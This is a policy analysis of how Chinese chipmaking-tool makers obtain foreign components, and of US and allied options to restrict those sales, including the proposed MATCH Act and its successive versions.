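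Chinese buyers have repeatedly stocked up before new controls took effect. Huawei built up several years' supply of critical US chips before the 2020 restrictions. In late July 2024, Reuters reported that controls on high-bandwidth memory were likely. Chinese companies were stockpiling the memory by early August, and the rule did not appear until December. CSIS contrasted this speed with the US system, which had updated its controls about once a year.

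Chinese buyers also bought scanners early, taking 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. Chinese toolmakers had just as much reason to buy parts early, and a shelf of flow controllers costs far less than a scanner. It is reasonable to infer that they did, but there are no published figures for their stocks of foreign parts. A spare power supply may last for years, but a stock of seals or chamber liners runs down quickly because these parts wear out in use.

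Fabs legitimately need spare parts to maintain their foreign tools. McGuire told Congress that allied governments largely do not restrict servicing. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it also applied for US licences covering its Chinese repair subsidiaries together with SwaySure or SiEn, two fabs that BIS later listed. BIS had approved none of the applications of this kind that the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed. ASML may not have needed the licences to supply the fabs, since most of its exports from the Netherlands require no US licence.

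A spare part delivered to a fab could end up with a toolmaker, which might install it or take it apart to copy it. US lawmakers raised the possibility of copying in their February 2026 letter, Tom's Hardware reported. The risk is plausible where a fab and a toolmaker have the same owner, as SwaySure and SiCarrier do. The lawmakers did not identify a specific part that had reached a toolmaker this way.

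The most detailed account of second-hand parts concerns China's prototype EUV scanner, which Reuters revealed in December 2025. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV scanners to China since 2019, so the builders could not buy a scanner to copy or a new set of parts. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that engineers obtained older ASML components on secondary markets. They also salvaged parts from used ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, many of them from Chinese auctions on sites such as Alibaba's. Some purchases went through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. TrendForce (2025) reports that some of the Nikon and Canon components were under export restrictions.

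These articles all rely on the same Reuters investigation and its unnamed sources, so they do not independently confirm its claims. The account is specific and credible, but it describes a government-backed research project that Huawei helps coordinate. It does not show that Naura or AMEC builds commercial tools from salvaged parts.

The prototype also shows the limits of salvage. It runs well enough for tests, but its builders have struggled to obtain optics as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML, and production is still years away. A laboratory building one machine can adapt it to whatever lens or stage it can buy at auction, but a toolmaker building twenty needs twenty matching sets of parts and a supply of replacements.

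Second-hand parts are more useful for keeping existing machines running. TechSpot reported that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers had upgraded older ASML DUV scanners with refurbished modules, which extended the machines' lives and slightly improved yields.

### What would show where the parts came from

Chinese toolmakers' growth does not prove that they are still getting foreign parts, though it is sometimes taken as evidence. Tom's Hardware reported that AMEC's 2025 revenue was more than five times its 2020 level, and that revenue at Piotech, which makes deposition tools, was roughly 13 times its 2020 level. The companies could have grown this much by continuing to import parts, by switching to Chinese suppliers, or by using a large stockpile bought in 2023. The right policy depends on which explanation is correct, because new controls could stop imports but could not affect parts already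 stockpiled.

Sales figures broken down by customer would show how much parts makers sell to Chinese toolmakers and how much to fabs. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained this kind of information from the five big toolmakers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, so a similar request to makers of valves, pumps and generators might succeed. The figures would need to include sales through distributors, because otherwise a shell company would look like any other small customer.

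The US government already has some of the data for American exports. Exporters report the buyer and the control-list classification of most shipments worth more than $2,500 through the Automated Export System. The individual filings are confidential, but officials could use them to total the EAR99 parts going to AMEC. The filings don't cover parts shipped from other countries, such as a pump sent from Japan.

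The most direct evidence would be a parts list for a new AMEC etcher that gave each part's maker, country of manufacture and production date. It would show how much of the machine was foreign. A Swiss generator made in 2026 would suggest a recent purchase, while one made in 2022 could have come from a stockpile or a used machine. The older generator's serial number might let the manufacturer identify the original buyer.

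## Ways to close the gap and what each would cost

US officials and lawmakers have four main options for keeping foreign parts from Chinese toolmakers. BIS could put every toolmaker on the Entity List. It could also give toolmakers Footnote 5 status and end the exemption for allied countries, as McGuire proposes. The House Select Committee and the lawmakers' letter of February 2026 favour country-wide controls on critical parts. Finally, allied governments could adopt matching controls.

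| Remedy | What it would stop | What it would miss | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every toolmaker and its affiliates | American parts of every kind, including EAR99 parts for AMEC | Foreign-made parts outside the EAR, and sales to fronts | BIS |
| Give toolmakers Footnote 5 status and end the allied exemption | Many foreign-made parts that are specially designed for chipmaking tools | Ordinary pumps, valves and generators | BIS, mostly against companies abroad |
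| Put US country-wide controls on named parts | Those parts, whoever the Chinese buyer is | Other parts, and foreign equivalents outside the EAR | BIS |
| Have allies adopt matching controls | Listed parts from every country that joins | Unlisted parts, and parts from countries that stay out | Each country's licensing and customs agencies |

The MATCH Act, a bill close to passing Congress in early December 2026, combines elements of all four approaches. The versions published so far would cover even some ordinary foreign-made pumps.

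### Listing every toolmaker

Adding every Chinese toolmaker to the Entity List would mainly affect AMEC, assuming it is still not on the list. American companies can generally sell AMEC parts that are not on the control list, and listing AMEC would end that. If the Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January 2027 as scheduled, BIS would not have to name each subsidiary in which a listed toolmaker owns at least half.

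BIS could get much the same result without listing anyone. Its end-use control on toolmaking covers only items on the control list. If BIS dropped that limit, an American supplier would need a licence for any part it knew was going into a Chinese chipmaking tool. The change would also cover new toolmakers BIS had not yet identified.

Neither step would affect a Swiss generator with little US content. AMEC could buy one from Comet instead of Advanced Energy, so the American company would lose the sale and AMEC would still get a generator.

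### Would Footnote 5 cover an ordinary pump?

McGuire's proposal is aimed at foreign-made parts like that generator. Its effect depends on the Footnote 5 rule's product scope, which is a list of control-list entries for chipmaking equipment. Suppose BIS adopts the proposal and a Japanese company wants to ship three parts to Naura:

- An electrostatic chuck shaped around one advanced etcher, with a chip in its temperature controller, would need a US licence. It is specially designed for a listed tool, and BIS presumes that the chip depends on US technology.
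- An ordinary vacuum pump would not need one. It fits none of the entries, so the chip in its controller makes no difference.
- A valve that the company developed for both etchers and glass-coating machines would usually not need one either, because it fails the "specially designed" test.

The proposal would close the gap for custom parts but leave it open for general-purpose ones. BIS could go further by dropping the list of entries. Its 2020 rule on Huawei has no such list and covers any foreign-made item that depends on certain US technology.

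Ending the exemption for every Footnote 5 company would affect tools as well as parts, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would need US licences to sell many of their tools to SMIC. That would put some of Tokyo Electron's large sales to restricted Chinese customers at risk. BIS could avoid most of the resulting conflict by ending the exemption only for sales to toolmakers.

### Country-wide controls on critical parts

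Under a country-wide control, every buyer in China needs a licence, so a Chinese toolmaker gains nothing by buying through a front company. BIS could also define a part by its performance instead of by the tool it was designed for. An entry might cover any chuck with more than a certain number of separately heated zones, or any generator that switches between power levels above a certain speed.

The control would also burden buyers who don't make chipmaking tools. A foreign-owned fab in China would need a licence for a replacement chuck unless BIS exempted it. A Chinese glass factory would also need a licence to replace a pump if BIS defined an entry too loosely.

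A US entry would not by itself stop a Japanese company from selling an equivalent part with little US content, so the lawmakers urged the administration in their letter to press allies for the same controls.

### Matching controls by allies

Allied governments have undisputed authority over their own companies and can inspect their factories. Because these governments' laws mostly restrict goods rather than buyers, the simplest step would be to add particular parts to their control lists.

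This would be easiest for lithography, because three governments could block most of the supply of lasers and lenses. Nearly all the DUV lasers come from Japan and the United States, and Germany has two of the few capable lens makers.

Controlling parts for etchers would require a much wider agreement. Edwards, which makes most of the pumps, is British, and Switzerland has leading makers of valves, generators and sensors. Neither country is in the EU, so an agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would leave Chinese toolmakers with good suppliers for many of an etcher's parts.

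### Does the MATCH Act reach the toolmakers?

Representative Baumgartner and ten co-sponsors introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2026. Its opening section lists 15 companies, including Naura, AMEC and SMEE, as warranting comprehensive export controls, and states that toolmakers in adversary countries "should not be permitted to utilize or benefit from" US or allied components. This section is a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force.

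The binding clauses apply to the three companies through the definition of a "covered facility". Most of that definition concerns fabs, but it also includes any facility owned by a Chinese company that makes or develops chipmaking tools. Naura's etcher factory is therefore a covered facility, even though it makes no chips. The clauses would also apply to a new toolmaker without BIS having to list it.

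The bill would require US agencies to place all covered facilities under "comprehensive" US restrictions, but it does not define "comprehensive". The agencies would also have to ask allied governments to require licences for sales to these facilities. If a country that makes the relevant equipment or components had not complied within 150 days, the agencies would have to prohibit exports of all "applicable items" from that country to covered facilities.

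An applicable item is anything that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. The definition expressly includes foreign-made items with any controlled US content and those containing a chip that presumably depends on US technology. Unlike the Footnote 5 rule, the definition isn't limited to chipmaking equipment. A general-purpose Japanese pump with a chip in its controller would be covered if it was going to Naura. A purely mechanical valve with no US content might not be, depending on how broadly the agencies read "can be made subject".

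The bill would also require country-wide controls on tools and components that China cannot make in high volume at a level comparable to the market leader's. These controls would not apply to existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

Baumgartner offered two later versions, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) and one for the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

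| | Bill of 2 April | Substitute of 20 April | Amendment of 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Naura, AMEC and SMEE | Yes, without legal force | No | No |
| Covers Chinese toolmakers' facilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers their sister companies and contractors as such | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Policy on licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

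Removing the names changes little because they were never in the binding clauses, but removing sister companies and contractors matters more. The April bill covered any facility "manufacturing at the direction of" a toolmaker, which would include a machine shop making chambers to Naura's drawings. Under the later versions, a foreign company might still be able to sell power transistors to a Chinese parts maker that builds generators for AMEC. The existing US end-use control would stop that sale only if the transistors were subject to the EAR and on the control list.

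Both later versions direct US agencies to consider country-wide controls on particular parts, such as electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers, and certain RF generators and matching networks. This list only partly matches the weak spots that Yole found in 2024. It omits mass flow controllers and vacuum transfer valves, which were hard to find in China for advanced processes, but includes generators and matching networks, where Chinese suppliers already competed on price, though not necessarily in the most advanced models.

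The April substitute could have gone much further, because one clause put country-wide controls on parts that "are incorporated into" certain tools already needing a licence for China. Read broadly, the clause would have covered the ordinary pumps in an advanced etcher, whoever in China bought them. The June version dropped it.

Both versions also contain a provision that could weaken the controls. Under it, nothing in the act may be read as directing US agencies to impose unilateral controls if allied controls do not have "the same practical effect". Its likely purpose is to protect American companies from restrictions that their foreign competitors don't face. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with allies could cite it as a reason to do less.

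### Where the bill stands

By mid-July 2026, Congress was moving to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill, and Beijing had denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

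On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). Its unnamed sources described the changes to the three measures as minor. In one measure, negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement to get US permission.

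As of 5 December, the MATCH Act is not law. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the three bills have just cleared the stage when the House and Senate reconcile their versions of the defence bill, which is when the White House usually seeks last changes.

The negotiators had not released the final text when the newspaper reported on 4 December, and it is unclear from press reports whether the text still covers toolmakers' facilities. That clause was in all three earlier versions, so it has probably survived if the changes really are minor. The deadline is also unclear. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, gave it as 150 days, which matches the original bill but not the June version.

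The most important definitions to check in the final text are those of a covered or "key" facility and then of an applicable item. If the facility definition no longer includes toolmakers, the act would still restrict sales of listed parts to them, but not sales of ordinary pumps. If the item definition covers only chipmaking equipment, the act would have the same weakness as McGuire's Footnote 5 proposal.

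### Would controls speed up Chinese substitution?

William Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS argued in November 2024 that US controls cost American companies sales and encourage Chinese buyers to switch to Chinese or other non-American suppliers. Lost sales also leave American companies with less money for research.

That same month, Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, in effect replied in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that China's drive to replace foreign suppliers began before the controls. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. The first broad US controls on chipmaking tools came in October 2022.

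Both arguments can be right. The Chinese government wanted local parts long before 2022, but a toolmaker has good reasons to keep using a foreign part that works. If it can no longer buy that part, it has to order from a Chinese supplier and help that supplier fix defects. The supplier also gets its part onto working production lines, where it can show that the part is reliable.

The effect therefore depends on how far behind the Chinese part is. Suppose Chinese companies would need eight years to match a foreign chuck if imports continued, but only five if imports stopped. A control would deny toolmakers a good chuck for five years, but it would also end their dependence on imports three years early. Now suppose Chinese companies could match an ordinary generator in two years with imports and in six months without. A control would deny toolmakers the generator for only six months, and the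 foreign supplier might lose the market permanently. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why controls make most sense for parts that Chinese suppliers are far from matching.

CSET's market-share data do not settle the dispute, because they cover whole tools, many of which contain foreign parts. A better test would compare the dates when toolmakers approved Chinese replacements for particular parts with the dates of the controls.

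### Allied resistance

The Dutch government has lobbied against the MATCH Act for months. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage, Stan reported. He objected to the bill's reach outside the United States and said he would ask Washington not to enforce it. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

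Supporters can reply that the bill gives allies time to act first. US agencies could lift their controls on a country's exports once that country adopted equivalent controls. American companies also have a legitimate complaint, since their sales to restricted Chinese customers fell between 2022 and 2024 while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose.

The Dutch objections may not be final. The Netherlands criticised US restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own controls on ASML's machines that year and has tightened them several times since. Controls on parts would be harder to negotiate because more countries would have to agree and many of the suppliers are small.

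The United States can pressure foreign parts makers because many of them need American customers, technology or components. But BIS cannot freely inspect a factory in Japan or Switzerland. If it imposed controls over those governments' objections, it could lose their help in checking where parts go.

### Retaliation

China has responded quickly to earlier controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its new chipmaking rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, less than two weeks after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced broad controls on rare earths. The two governments suspended both 2025 measures in November.

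The United States may give up a control on parts to protect supplies of something else, as it did with the Affiliates Rule, which BIS could suspend on its own authority. The MATCH Act would create a legal duty to issue regulations, with only one short extension allowed, so it would be harder for a president to bargain them away. The controls would be more durable, but US negotiators would lose a concession they could offer if China cut off critical minerals.

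The risk of Chinese retaliation is a weaker objection to a small change, such as listing AMEC, than to the whole MATCH Act. But China could still treat a narrow rule on parts as a breach of the current truce.

### Stockpiling before the deadline

If the president signed the MATCH Act on 20 December 2026 with a 240-day deadline, the controls on allied exports would be due by 17 August 2027, or by 16 October with a 60-day extension. Chinese companies stocked up on memory chips within weeks in 2024, so Chinese toolmakers would have ample time to buy parts.

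A toolmaker could store several years' supply of chucks or flow controllers if it could predict which models it would need, but fast-wearing seals and liners would run out sooner. New etcher designs may also need parts that did not exist when the toolmaker stocked up.

The June version requires an administration seeking an extension to report the steps it has taken against stockpiling, but it requires no such report for the first 240 days. BIS could reduce stockpiling by immediately restricting American parts and foreign parts already subject to the EAR. It can usually issue export rules without advance notice. Allied governments would have to act early to restrict other foreign parts.

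### The cost to parts makers

Yole's 2024 projection implies about $2.5 billion of foreign subsystem sales, which gives a rough idea of the revenue at stake. Sales to toolmakers alone must have been lower, because that figure includes sales to fabs, though the market has probably grown since.

Most of the new losses would probably fall on companies in Japan, Switzerland, Britain and Germany. BIS has already listed most Chinese toolmakers, so American suppliers have less left to lose, apart from sales to AMEC and sales from their foreign factories.

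A country-wide control on vacuum pumps would affect makers of glass, solar panels and medicines, and would hurt pump companies that sell little to chipmakers. A control on sales to Chinese toolmakers would spare those manufacturers, but suppliers would have to find out what each Chinese buyer makes. It could also block sales unrelated to chips. For example, Naura's factories for solar and battery equipment would count as a toolmaker's facilities under the MATCH Act's definition.

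BIS could limit the damage by controlling only the best-performing models of a part. This would work well for valves, since Yole regards the most advanced ones as almost a separate market. Toolmakers could still buy ordinary valves, which Chinese suppliers are already close to providing, for their older etchers.
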